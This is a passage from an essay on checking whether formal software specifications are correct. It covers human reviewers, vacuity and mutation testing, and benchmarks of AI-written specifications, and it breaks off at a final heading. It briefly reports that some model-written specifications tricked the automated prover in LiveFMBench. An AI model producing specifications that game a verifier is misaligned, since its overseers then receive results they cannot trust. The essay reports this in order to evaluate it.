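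One task was to write a formula requiring the red light to be on at exactly one moment. A researcher answered with a formula that means "eventually red is on, and from the next moment it is always off". This is too weak because it also allows red to be on at earlier moments. More than a dozen students made the same kind of error.

The experimenters made a mistake too. Greenman and colleagues give "(always Red) until (not Red)" as an example of a wrong answer and call it unsatisfiable, meaning that no run makes it true. But under their own definition of "until", it is true of every run that starts with the red light off, because no earlier moment exists at which "always Red" has to hold.

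The formulas in these surveys were short and served no practical purpose, and participants had no tool to try them out. In real work, an engineer can run a tool that searches for violations, which would expose some of these mistakes, but not any that the program and the formula share.

Reading formulas was easier than writing them in every group, which is encouraging if AI systems write the formulas and people read them. But besides translating a formula into English, a reviewer has to work out everything it allows and decide whether all of it is acceptable.

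### Judging what a specification guarantees

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested people on this harder task using signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that handles measured quantities and time intervals. For example, □[0,20](x < 10) means that x is always below 10 from time 0 to time 20. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) argues for STL partly on the grounds that people can easily put such formulas into ordinary language. Siu's team found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people can interpret specifications in temporal logic, but none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

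The researchers recruited 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, and showed each participant 30 positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who stood still. Each position came with a specification of the plans that blue might follow. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, some plan that meets it loses, or no plan can meet it.

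A made-up specification in the same style is:

always[0,20] (blue avoids red) and eventually[0,20] (blue reaches the flag)

Both parts are sensible, and many plans that satisfy them win. But the specification is too weak, because it also allows blue to reach the flag and stay there. The typical mistake in the experiment was to accept specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

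Participants answered correctly 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%, but always answering "valid" would score about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants got most of the valid specifications right but most of those that let blue lose wrong. A reviewer with this bias is least useful when the specification is too weak, which is also the fault a proof is least likely to expose.

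Participants saw the specifications as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. Most preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. This result suggests that having software translate every formula into plain English would not be enough.

Training has helped only a little so far. People who were more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and the 13 participants who were familiar with them were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested learning by doing. Some participants constructed example plans before they judged a specification, and some also received feedback on whether their plans met it. Accuracy was 65% overall, with no significant difference between these participants and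 those who only judged. This is higher than in the earlier study, but the two figures are not comparable because the game was different.

Siu's team warns against applying the 45% to real work. Engineers usually know their own system, and they have more to lose from a wrong answer than participants who earned 67 cents for each right one. Specifications with preconditions and postconditions may also be easier to understand, since the reader doesn't have to imagine a whole sequence of moments. The closest evidence comes from Z, an older language that describes an operation by the state before and after it. Siu and colleagues report that students on a specification course interpreted Z's symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79%, and incomplete operations 63%.

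### Judging examples instead of formulas

Another approach is to ask people about single cases. TiCoder, a research tool developed largely at Microsoft Research, does this for programs written by a language model. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives an example in which a user asks for a function to "find the shared elements from two lists". The model writes several candidate programs and several tests, and TiCoder asks the user about two of the tests:

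- common([1,2,3], [2,3,4]) = [2,3]: the user answers yes.
- common([1,2,2], [2,2,3]) = [2,2]: the user answers no.

TiCoder then discards every candidate that conflicts with these answers. The user may never have thought about repeated numbers before seeing the question, much as Meyer had not considered reserved files until he formalised the "copy" operation.

The user's two answers do not strictly establish Lahiri's conclusion that the result should list each shared number once. A program that ignores any number occurring twice in the same list would also fit both answers, returning [2,3] in the first case and an empty list in the second. The order of the result is also open, because in the accepted test the shared numbers appear in the same ascending order in both lists. More tests could settle these two points, but a person or a tool has to come up with them. For some requirements, such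 as that a server must eventually answer every request, no example is decisive, because no finite recording can prove that the server will never answer.

TiCoder ranks tests by how evenly they split the candidate programs. With ten candidates, a test that five pass and five fail scores 1, a test that only one passes scores 1/9, and a test that all ten pass or all ten fail scores 0. This keeps the number of questions small. But if all ten programs contain the same misinterpretation of the request, a test that would reveal it scores 0, so the scoring gives no reason to show it to the user.

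Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried the method on 15 programmers. Six worked in industry and nine in academia, although Lahiri describes them all as professional developers. For each of three small tasks, the experimenters prepared four faulty programs from GPT-3.5 and one correct solution. Participants could run the programs, and had 15 minutes to identify the correct one or conclude that there was none. Each participant did one task with only the list of programs, one after accepting or rejecting two tests, and one after supplying the expected outputs for two tests.

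With only the list, participants were right 40% of the time. This rose to 84% when they accepted or rejected tests, and they also reported less mental effort. When they supplied outputs, they were right 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Their answers removed one or two faulty programs from the list, but this can't explain most of the gain, since it would raise the success rate of a random pick only from 20% to between 25% and 33%.

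One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with the output 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the tool had proposed 3, some participants might have accepted that too. In another task, both proposed outputs were wrong and everyone rejected them, so people don't simply approve whatever they see. But those outputs were easier to judge. Accepting one of them meant agreeing that "Hello_world" consists only of lowercase letters and an underscore.

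If the user answers a question wrongly, TiCoder discards every correct program. In a separate simulation with a user who never makes mistakes, five questions raised the share of correct programs by about 46 percentage points. Real users make mistakes, so they would gain less. The 15 programmers also worked from a written description of each task, so the study measured how well they understood someone else's request. It did not test people who had yet to decide what they wanted.

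### How much there is to read

The specifications in these experiments were at most a few lines long, while those of real systems can run to thousands. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to the processor and memory. "seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel", published by Gerwin Klein and colleagues in 2009, reports an abstract specification of about 4,900 lines, 8,700 lines of C code and a proof of about 200,000 lines.

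The proof is about 23 times as long as the code, but the proof checker checks it, so people don't need to read it. People still have to read the specification, which is more than half as long as the code and is written for Isabelle, in a language that far fewer people can read than C.

A reader checking one part of the specification still has to look up the definitions it uses. The abstract specification describes the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, in a few lines that amount to "take the set of all threads that are ready to run, pick any one and switch to it, or else switch to the idle thread". To understand this, the reader has to find out what makes a thread "ready" and what changes in memory when the kernel "switches", and has to know that "pick any" and "or else" leave the choice to the kernel. A kernel that always switched to the idle thread, and so never ran anyone's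 program, would satisfy this definition.

A theorem about the specification can be even shorter. In 2011 Thomas Sewell and colleagues proved that seL4 enforces integrity, which means roughly that a program can't alter another program's data without permission. It is easy to understand this property and why someone would want it. But the formal version has to define "alter" and "permission" in terms of the kernel's state, and the abstract specification describes how that state changes.

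Even in the sorting specification, the meaning of the line "ys is a rearrangement of xs" depends on how a library defines "rearrangement". If the library defines it as "has the same set of elements", the specification is too weak, and a reader can't tell without reading that definition.

### Reviewing specifications drafted by AI

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often people notice that an AI-drafted specification is wrong. A direct test would mix correct drafts with drafts that contain known errors and count how many errors reviewers find. There is some reason to expect poor results. Experts once labelled a GPT-4 specification of the shared-elements task "strong", but Lahiri notes that a program can satisfy it by returning an empty list.

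The closest recent studies measure other things. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) studies people who formalise proofs with AI tools. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated specifications of 14 functions from real software projects. They scored the tool's specifications about the same as the reference ones, with no statistically significant difference. The tool's specifications may have been as good as the reference ones, or the students may have missed what was wrong with them. Siu's experiment makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

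*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports a study in which seven master's students with six weeks' experience of the verification language Dafny filled in missing specifications and proof steps. They completed more tasks, and worked faster, with help from an AI tool. Each task came with tests that would pass only if the specification was correct, so the students did not have to judge its correctness themselves.

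## How can a specification be checked when no correct version exists to compare it with?

In the study of Dafny students, the experimenters could use tests to check whether a specification was correct because they already knew the right answer, but in ordinary work nobody does. Lahiri points out that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is right, and nobody can ask the user about every input. Chechik, Kang and colleagues write in *Specification Engineering*, a report on a September 2025 research seminar, that researchers still understand little about how to validate specifications.

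Some methods can still expose many faulty specifications. Most come from software testing, and they need something to compare the specification with, such as the program, a few examples or an existing product.

### Contradictions and vacuity

The easiest check to run assumes only that the author meant the specification to allow some things and rule out others. To test a precondition, a tool uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to look for an input that satisfies it. In the earlier example, where a list must have both fewer than ten items and more than a hundred, the solver determines that no such input exists.

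Some contradictions appear only when one part of a program uses another. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gives the example of a function that looks for an item between two positions in a list, beg and end. Its postcondition requires the answer i to satisfy beg < i < end. This is impossible when the function is called with beg = 0 and end = 1, because no whole number lies strictly between them. Dafny still assumes that the result satisfies the postcondition, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. In the example, Dafny verifies that an item of the list [42, 43] equals 45.

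An older remedy, called smoke testing, inserts the statement "false" at various points in the program and tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, either the assumptions at that point contradict each other or the program never gets there. Tomb and Joshi instead find out which facts a successful proof used. Their tool attaches a label to each line of the program and each clause of the specification, and the solver returns the labels it needed:

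- If the statement to be proved is not on the list, the solver proved it from contradictory assumptions.
- If a precondition is not on the list, the proof doesn't need it.
- If a line of the program is not on the list, the specification doesn't constrain that line, or the program never reaches it.

They illustrate the last two cases with a binary search that has a precondition but no postcondition. Dafny proves only that the program never reads outside the array. That proof doesn't need the precondition that the array is sorted, and it would still hold if the lines that return the answer returned any other number.

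Tomb and Joshi ran the tool on four bodies of Dafny code, including two of Amazon's cryptographic libraries, and got 707 warnings. About three quarters concerned redundant assumptions or assertions, which are untidy but do not make a proof meaningless. The most serious problem they found was a contradiction in axioms that Dafny itself generates, which accounted for 69 warnings in one library. The check added between 20% and 73% to total verification time, but the median proof took at most 6% longer. On the one project where the researchers could compare the methods, smoke testing produced 2,897 warnings and the new tool produced 78. The new tool can still miss gaps, because solvers sometimes list facts that the proof did not need.

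In temporal logic, the classic example of vacuity is the formula "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgement", which is true of a system that never receives a request. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM published an efficient test for this in 1997. The test replaces part of the formula with something more demanding and checks the system again. If "acknowledgement" becomes "false", the formula requires every request to be followed by something impossible, so it can hold only if there are no requests. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuity detection in general as a search for properties that hold and can be strengthened without failing. Beer's team reported that typically about 20% of formulas were vacuous in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that the cause was always a real problem in the design, the specification or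 the model of the environment.

Human reviewers have also missed vacuity in deployed software. In January 2022, Notional Finance, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, found that one of its verified programs had a flaw that could let someone spend the same money twice. *IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, reports that part of the specification was vacuous and that manual inspection had missed it.

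A specification can pass all these tests and still be much too weak. "The output is in order" is neither contradictory nor vacuous, since it rules out [3,1,2]. IronSpec, a set of tools for Dafny that Goldweber's team presented in 2024, includes a simple check that catches this mistake. The check examines the specification without trying to prove anything. It raises a high-severity flag if the postconditions mention none of the input or none of the output, and a medium-severity flag if they cover only part of the output.

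The team applied IronSpec to six verified open-source systems and found ten errors in their specifications. IronSpec's flags led to five of the ten, although only one of those five had a flag rated high. Two of the ten were in Amazon's encryption library, where the postconditions for encrypting and decrypting a message covered only some fields of the result. A program that returned a single zero byte for every message would have passed verification. Amazon's actual code appeared to be correct.

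A specification can easily pass this check by accident. If the sorting specification also requires the output to have the same length as the input, its postconditions mention the input and the high flag disappears, but the specification still accepts [0,0,0].

### Changing the specification and proving it again

Mutation testing involves making a small, deliberate change and checking whether the proof still succeeds. The change can be to the program, as when Fonseca's team manually disabled IronFleet's protection against repeated requests. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't require whatever the change removed.

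IronSpec changes the specification and leaves the program alone. It proceeds in four steps:

1. It makes many copies of the specification, each with one small change, such as < in place of ≤ or "or" in place of "and".
2. It discards every copy that is equivalent to the original or weaker, because the program is bound to satisfy those.
3. It discards copies that have become vacuous.
4. It runs the whole proof again with each remaining copy.

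A surviving copy requires something the original specification did not, and the program still meets it. The developer then has to decide whether the original should have required it too. For preconditions, the tool instead looks for weaker copies that still work, which can show that a precondition excludes inputs the program could have handled.

Suppose the specification of sorting requires only that the output is in order, and the program always returns the empty list. A tool makes a copy of the specification and changes ≤ to <, so the copy requires a strictly increasing output. The empty list satisfies the copy too, so the tool reports it, and someone has to ask why a sorting program never returns two equal numbers. A correct sorting program turns [2,1,1] into [1,1,2], which is not strictly increasing. It fails the copy, so the tool reports nothing, although the original specification is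 just as weak.

Goldweber and colleagues got a similar result with a faulty sorting specification. One mutated copy survived with an incorrect program, and none survived with a correct one. They attribute the second result to extra proof annotations in the correct program, but changing one symbol could not have supplied the missing clause, which would require the output to be a rearrangement of the input. Mutation alters what the author wrote, so it is better at finding a clause that is slightly wrong than one that is absent.

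Across all the specifications in the evaluation, 61 altered copies survived, and the team judged 13 of them to be false alarms. All 13 were among the 25 survivors from real systems, so more than half of the warnings about real systems were false. The overall rate is lower because the total includes small examples with errors that the researchers had planted or taken from earlier work. Of the other 12 survivors from real systems, three showed that part of a model was never used, and nine pointed to faults in two systems. One was a verified file server, daisy-nfsd, whose specification would have accepted a program that always answered certain requests with an error. Its developers already knew about this.

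The largest runs took about three hours on a cluster of 21 servers. A person then had to understand each survivor, which took the team tens of minutes to several hours. People may need more help with this than a tool usually gives. In a study that Chechik and colleagues summarize, students learning the specification language Alloy received various hints about their mistakes, including examples showing that their specification was wrong. Only hints that located the error exactly improved their immediate performance, and none improved what they remembered later.

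### Trying single cases

A tester can also choose a particular input and output and check whether the specification correctly accepts or rejects that output. IronSpec's manual does this with short proofs. To test the sorting specification, the tester might state that it rejects the output [42,500] for the input [42,1,500], because a number is missing. If the specification requires only that the output is in order, the prover can't prove that statement. This failure doesn't establish a fault, because a prover may also fail to prove a true statement that needs more explanation. The tester therefore uses the prover to try to prove the opposite, that the specification accepts [42,500]. That proof succeeds, which shows conclusively that the specification is faulty.

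Such proofs are usually easy because they concern specific values. The team wrote 70 of them for five small specifications. The prover completed 49 without help, and the other 21 needed an average of 1.7 extra lines each.

The method was most useful on QBFT, a protocol that lets computers in a blockchain network agree on the next block of transactions even if some of them are malicious. Its specification includes a description of what an attacker can do. The team tested whether the specification let an attacker copy valid signatures from a message it had received into another kind of message, as a real attacker could. It did not. When the researchers corrected this, the safety proof for the whole system failed, because a second error, whose effect the first had hidden, let the attacker send honest computers' signatures that it had never received. The original proof had succeeded despite these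 two errors and a third, related one that the team found in the specification of a function that creates new blocks.

In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) turns single cases into a score. The two-part method needs a set of tests, each with an input i and a correct output o.

First, the specification φ should accept every correct pair. In the notation for preconditions and postconditions, this means that

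{true} x := i; y := o {φ(x, y)}

holds for every test. If it fails for a pair that is really correct, the specification is too strong.

Second, the tool replaces each correct output with several altered ones, and the specification should reject them:

score = altered outputs rejected / altered outputs tried

A low score suggests that the specification is too weak. The method needs only the tests, not a program or a correct specification. The tool writes a tiny Dafny program that returns the chosen output, then runs the verifier to try to prove the postcondition. It can't evaluate φ directly, because specifications often contain phrases such as "for every integer", and no computer can check every integer one at a time. A failed proof might again mean only that the verifier missed a proof that exists. Lahiri considers this unlikely here, because the verifier has just succeeded with the correct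 output and needs almost the same reasoning for the altered one.

The GPT-4 specification of the shared-elements task, which human reviewers had labelled strong, has two clauses:

- If a number is in the result, then it is in both lists.
- No number occurs twice in the result.

For the inputs [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the correct output is [2,3], and the specification accepts it. Here is how it treats five altered outputs, chosen for illustration, before and after a repair that replaces "if … then" in the first clause with "if and only if":

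| Altered output | Original specification | Repaired specification |
|---|---|---|
| [2,3,4] | Rejects (4 is not in the first list) | Rejects |
| [2,2,3] | Rejects (2 occurs twice) | Rejects |
| [1,2,3] | Rejects (1 is not in the second list) | Rejects |
| [] | Accepts | Rejects (2 and 3 are missing) |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects (3 is missing) |
| Score | 3 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The original specification forbids wrong numbers in the result but never requires the right ones. Lahiri's own test uses different lists and also gives a score of 0.6. The repaired specification has to keep its second clause, because the "if and only if" clause alone would accept [2,2,3] and score 4 out of 5. Lahiri's later article prints only the "if and only if" clause as the corrected version.

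The score depends heavily on how the tool alters the outputs. If all five alterations had added a number to [2,3], the original specification would have rejected every one and scored 5 out of 5. Lahiri's tool chooses at random between dropping an item and inserting one. The later article suggests that alterations should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems actually make, which is sensible, but someone has to know what those mistakes are. An alteration can also produce a correct answer by accident. The task allows the result to be in any order, so [3,2] is as good as [2,3], and a specification that accepts it should not lose points.

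Lahiri tried to score 153 Dafny specifications and succeeded with 64. Many of the others failed because the tool could not read their Dafny files properly, and some because the proofs were hard for the verifier. For instance, the verifier has to check every number up to 96 to confirm that 97 is prime. Among the 64, specifications that people had labelled strong mostly scored above 0.66, and those labelled weak mostly scored below it.

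At least three of the specifications labelled strong were too weak. One was for the shared-elements task, and another was for a program that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. The second specification required only that the answer be at least as large as every difference, so for the list [1,5] it accepted 1,000 as well as 4.

In three other cases, the specification failed the first part of the check because the test cases were wrong. Somebody had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. Lahiri's later article mentions two such cases and describes the specifications as inconsistent, but the 2024 paper lists three and attributes the errors to the tests. When a specification and a test disagree, the method shows only that one of them is wrong.

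Random testing can supply more cases than people would write. In property-based testing, a tool generates many inputs and looks for one that violates a stated property. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a post on the research blog Proofs and Intuitions, reports that this approach flagged as too weak about 10% of the human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks for verified programming.

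### Running the specification as if it were a product

If a specification is detailed enough, a computer can run it. Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, has a specification that describes the effect of every instruction. Alastair Reid and colleagues at Arm made it executable and ran it on the programs the company already used to test processors.

Arm's slides on the project list the stages of progress. At first, a computer could not parse the specification. Later, the specification could not get the simulated processor out of its reset state, then could not execute the first instruction, then the first hundred. Eventually it passed 99% of the tests. The tests for v8-A, one version of the architecture, consisted of 11,000 programs with more than two billion instructions. Those for v8-M, the version for small devices, consisted of 3,500 programs with more than 250 million.

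Even that many tests did not exercise every part of the specification. The engineers measured which parts the tests missed, and one was the case in which the product of two numbers is exactly −3.0 while the processor is set to round towards minus infinity.

They also compared the specification with the designs of real processors. A tool takes the contents of the registers before an instruction runs, uses the specification to work out what they should be afterwards, and checks whether the design can produce anything else. Arm (2017) names eight processors checked this way by projects at its Cambridge site. As with Lahiri's tests, a disagreement does not by itself show which side is wrong, but the engineers had to resolve it before they could go on.

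Reid (2017) advised anyone who depends on a formal specification to test it and give it several uses. Different users run into different errors. Arm's specification could also boot an operating system and generate test cases, and a mistake that doesn't affect one of these uses may prevent another from working. Most specifications written for a single proof are never checked in this way.

Running a specification is a poor way to find out what can never happen. *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification*, a blog post by Reid, explains that an executable specification is good at describing what each instruction does but does not state overall properties, in particular what must not be allowed. So an engineer who adds a new instruction could break a basic security guarantee without anyone noticing.

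Reid checked Arm's detailed specification against general statements in the English text of Arm's manual about security and about exceptions, the events that interrupt a program. He wrote these statements as formal properties and used a tool to check whether they follow from the specification. In *Who guards the guards?* (2017), he treats the properties as a second, higher-level specification, which processor designers can review without being experts in formal verification. He also looked for ways to stop the two specifications from containing the same mistakes. Arm had already tested the v8-M specification extensively, but Reid's method exposed twelve more errors, including two that affected security, and Arm fixed them all.

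Amazon combined proofs and random testing for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. Cedar should allow a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. Its developers wrote a simple model of this behaviour, first in Dafny and later in Lean, and a separate, faster version in Rust for actual use. They proved general consequences of the model, for example that a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule. They also ran both versions on large numbers of random rules and requests and looked for different answers.

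*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) reports that the proofs exposed 4 bugs in the component that checks rules for mistakes before anyone uses them. Random testing exposed 21 more in various parts of Cedar. These totals don't separate errors in the model from errors in the Rust code. The method works well for Cedar because the model is much simpler than the Rust code, so people can read it, and the two differ enough that many mistakes in one will not appear in the other.

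### Comparing separately produced versions

Amazon's developers had to write Cedar twice, but a language model can produce a second version of a small program in seconds. Clover, a research system from Stanford, uses this ability to check programs. It starts with three descriptions of the same task: the program, its formal specification, and an English comment explaining the program's purpose.

Clover first uses Dafny to verify the program against the specification. Then it hides parts of the material and has a language model reconstruct them. In one check, the model writes a new program from the specification alone, and Clover tests whether the new and old programs produce the same outputs on the same inputs. In another, the model writes a new specification from the English comment alone, and Dafny tries to prove that it is equivalent to the old one. Clover runs six checks in all and accepts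 the material only if it passes every one.

In tests on textbook-level programs, Clover accepted up to 87% of the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. It also found six incorrect programs in a set of 50 human-written ones. Clover rejects correct examples mainly because all six checks have to succeed, and a language model can fail to reconstruct something that was right. In *Clover*, a talk about the system, Sun and Sheng expect that further work can raise the acceptance rate without making it easier for incorrect code to pass.

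Zero incorrect acceptances is an impressive result, but the examples were small and familiar, and a familiar task can hide a gap in the specification. If a specification requires only that a list be in order, a model asked to write a program from it may still produce a complete sorting program, because sorting is such a familiar task. The program's outputs then match those of the original, so this check doesn't reveal that the specification fails to require the output to contain the same items as the input. The check from the English comment might reveal the omission if the comment states that requirement. The versions also come from the same model, so they may share the same mistakes.

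### An omission that every version shares

In the bank example, suppose nobody has written down that customers expect transactions from the same day to stay in order. The two-clause sorting specification is neither contradictory nor vacuous, and it covers all of the input and output. The general properties people are likely to think of also follow from it, such as that the oldest transaction comes first and that none disappears.

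If no test contains two transactions from the same day, the specification can score 5 out of 5 on Lahiri's measure. Mutation doesn't help, because changing ≤ to < produces a specification that a correct program fails when two dates are equal, and the tool discards it. A second specification drafted from the same request will probably have the same gap, so Clover would find the two equivalent. The bank's old software might reveal the difference if it happened to keep such transactions in order and someone tested it on a suitable example. A person would still have to recognize that the difference matters.

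All these methods compare the specification with some other expression of what people want. Even a test for vacuity does this, because it presumes that the author meant to exclude something. If every available expression leaves out the same thing, the comparison reveals no fault. A question like TiCoder's would settle the bank's case immediately, but only if a person or tool came up with an example with two payments on the same day.

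## How good are the specifications that AI systems write?

Nobody can give a simple figure for how well AI models write specifications, because every way of grading them passes some wrong ones or fails some right ones. Proofs are easier to grade, because a proof checker settles whether each one is right. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), for example, reports that the company's language model, Claude, has proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

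### What the scores measure

In some experiments, a model writes a specification from a description in ordinary language; in others, it has to infer from a program what the program is meant to do. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that reads Python code and its documentation, infers properties, and tests them on generated inputs. For example, given functions that compress and decompress files, such an agent might infer that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. If a test fails, either the code has a bug or the agent inferred a property that nobody intended.

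A specification written from a description can be wrong because the description is ambiguous or incomplete. Code is exact, but it includes the programmer's mistakes, and a reader can't always tell those from the intended behavior. A specification written from code can therefore repeat the mistakes.

Researchers have graded the results in four main ways:

- They try to verify a program against the specification. A specification that is too weak passes this test more easily than a good one.
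- They try the specification on correct and incorrect outputs. The grade then depends on which outputs they chose.
- They hide a reference specification from the model and require a proof that the model's version is equivalent to it. This exposes specifications that are too weak and ones that are too strong, but only if the reference is right and someone can find the proof.
- They count the real bugs that the specification exposes. A specification can expose one bug and still accept many other wrong programs.

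### Results up to 2025

In 2024 Madeline Endres and colleagues published a study in which language models wrote postconditions for Java functions. The study used Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large projects. According to Lahiri, who took part in the study, the postconditions caught about one bug in eight. Daikon, an older tool that monitors a running program and reports conditions that always held, had missed some of these bugs. GPT-4's postconditions scored much better than those of GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama at both accepting correct behaviour and rejecting incorrect behaviour.

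Models were more reliable when they had less to write. *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, a 2025 review by Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, compares single assertions, which state what should hold at one point in a program or circuit, with complete specifications. AssertLLM, a tool for hardware designs, got 89% of its assertions right, and Laurel succeeded with just over half of the helper assertions it wrote for Dafny proofs. Complete specifications often took several attempts, and many of those for Java programs failed verification despite looking sensible to a reader. A tool called SpecGen wrote specifications that 279 of 384 programs could be verified against, but that figure doesn't show how many of the specifications were too weak.

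Two benchmarks from 2025, VERINA and CLEVER, use Lean and score the specification separately from the program and its proof. VERINA evaluates specifications mainly with tests. The best model at the time wrote an acceptable specification for about half of VERINA's tasks and completed very few of the proofs. CLEVER requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a hidden reference specification.

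In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) doubt that CLEVER's scores reveal much about how good the specifications are. Experts need a lot of time to write the reference specifications and may make mistakes in them. Proving that a model's specification is equivalent to the reference is also so hard that even strong models rarely succeed, and a failure doesn't show whether the specification was wrong or the model couldn't find the proof.

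Scores on these benchmarks have since risen, but it isn't always clear which skill has improved. The AI company Logical Intelligence (2026) announced in May that its agent Aleph had scored 100% on VERINA, and said that the benchmark's creators had confirmed the result. VERINA has separate tasks, so a single score doesn't show how good Aleph's specifications are. An agent could get a perfect score for proofs using only specifications that people wrote.

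### Grading by test cases

Yang's team built a benchmark of its own, COINS, which avoids equivalence proofs by trying each specification on single cases, much as Lahiri had done in Dafny. It uses the 164 exercises of HumanEval, a popular set of small programming problems. One of them asks for a program that sorts the items at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leaves the others where they are. For example, [5,6,3,4,8,9,2] should become [2,6,3,4,8,9,5]. The reference specification, which a person wrote, has three clauses:

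- The output is a rearrangement of the input.
- Items at positions not divisible by three stay the same.
- Items at positions divisible by three are in ascending order.

The model receives the description and a correct program, and writes a specification for Rocq. The grading then has three steps:

1. Rocq must be able to read the specification.
2. A language model must prove that the specification accepts the correct output for each test input. There are about 756 of these tests per exercise on average.
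3. For each of ten wrong outputs, a language model judges whether the specification accepts it. If the answer is yes, the model tries to prove it, and a successful proof disqualifies the specification.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 46 specifications out of 164 (28%) passing every step. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, with 2.

These scores are very low, but much of the difficulty lies in the second step. When Yang and colleagues applied this step to specifications written by human experts, only 50 of the 164 passed, even with the best of six models at finding the proofs, again Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Most of the specifications that failed were presumably right, and the model had failed to prove at least one of several hundred small theorems. Gemini's 46 should therefore be compared with a number closer to 50 than to 164.

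The third step can make the opposite mistake. If the model incorrectly labels a wrong output as rejected by the specification, it never attempts the proof, and a specification that is too weak passes. A weak specification can also pass because the wrong outputs come from copies of the correct program with one operator changed. Such a change to a sorting program can leave items out of order but rarely adds numbers that weren't in the input, so a specification without the rearrangement clause might reject all ten outputs.

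COINS also makes the task easier by giving the model a correct program to read, which someone drafting a specification for new software does not have. But the newest models in the study date from the end of 2025, so its scores probably understate what current models can do.

HumanEval has been public for years, so models may have seen its exercises during training. *LiveFMBench* (2026) addresses this with 630 C programs, 360 of them newly collected. The models write specifications in ACSL, a specification language for C. Accuracy fell by about 20% once the researchers excluded specifications that tricked the automated prover or ignored constraints in the surrounding code. Results improved significantly when models were allowed more attempts or longer reasoning.

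### Whole systems in TLA+

Engineers use the language TLA+ to specify whole systems, such as a group of servers that share a database. A TLA+ specification describes the states the system may start in and the steps it may take from each state. A program called a model checker then visits every state the system can reach and checks the stated properties, such as that no two servers hold the same lock. Engineers usually check a small version of the system, such as one with three servers, to keep the number of states manageable.

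Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) use this method to grade models in *TLA+-Bench*. They collected 403 specifications that had passed a model checker, each with a configuration file that names the properties to check. Models wrote specifications from plain-language descriptions. Every model produced valid TLA+ far more often than correct TLA+. The strongest was correct 16% of the time, and no open model exceeded 1%. Accuracy fell sharply on harder systems.

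The 16% rose to 26% when the strongest model also received the names that the configuration uses, so mismatched names caused part of the failure. If the configuration refers to a property called "NoConflict" and the model has called it "Exclusive", the checker can't find it, however good the specification is. Even 26% is low, given that the models had a description of a finished system. Language models wrote those descriptions, presumably with access to the specifications, so the descriptions are probably more complete than an engineer's first request would be.

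The model checker's result is exact, but only for the properties listed in the configuration. If the only property is that two servers never hold the same lock, a specification in which no server ever takes a lock satisfies it vacuously. The configuration therefore also has to require progress, for example that a server waiting for a lock eventually gets it.

*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), a benchmark of 205 specifications and 30 models, attributes some of the models' difficulty with TLA+ to a shortage of it in their training data. If that is right, scores could improve quickly once AI companies train on more TLA+, even if the models get no better at working out what people want.

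### Inferring specifications from code

AI-written specifications seem to work better in practice than these scores suggest, at least for finding bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the code of another Anthropic product in Lean, and sometimes in TLA+. He reported that a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs.

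Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call this "genuinely good news", but add that such a run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. They write for Runtime Verification, which sells verification, so they have an interest in the distinction, but it is a fair one. A developer can confirm each reported bug without trusting the specification that led to it. If the run reports no more bugs, the developer would have to trust the specification to conclude that none are left.

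Trust in AI-written specifications would often be misplaced, according to *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), a study of 1,403 C programs. The model is given a requirement in ordinary language and a program that may or may not satisfy it, and writes a specification in ACSL. The verification tool Frama-C then tries to prove that the program meets the specification. The proof should fail if the program is wrong, but it sometimes succeeded, either because the specification was too weak or because the faulty program had misled the model. At best, more elaborate prompts reduced the problem without eliminating it.

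The same study compared this approach with HoarePrompt, in which a model reasons about the program in ordinary language without a prover. HoarePrompt better predicted whether a program met its requirement. Adding a formal proof did not improve accuracy, because the proof relied on a specification that the model had written while looking at the suspect code.

### Anthropic's experiment with 21 known bugs

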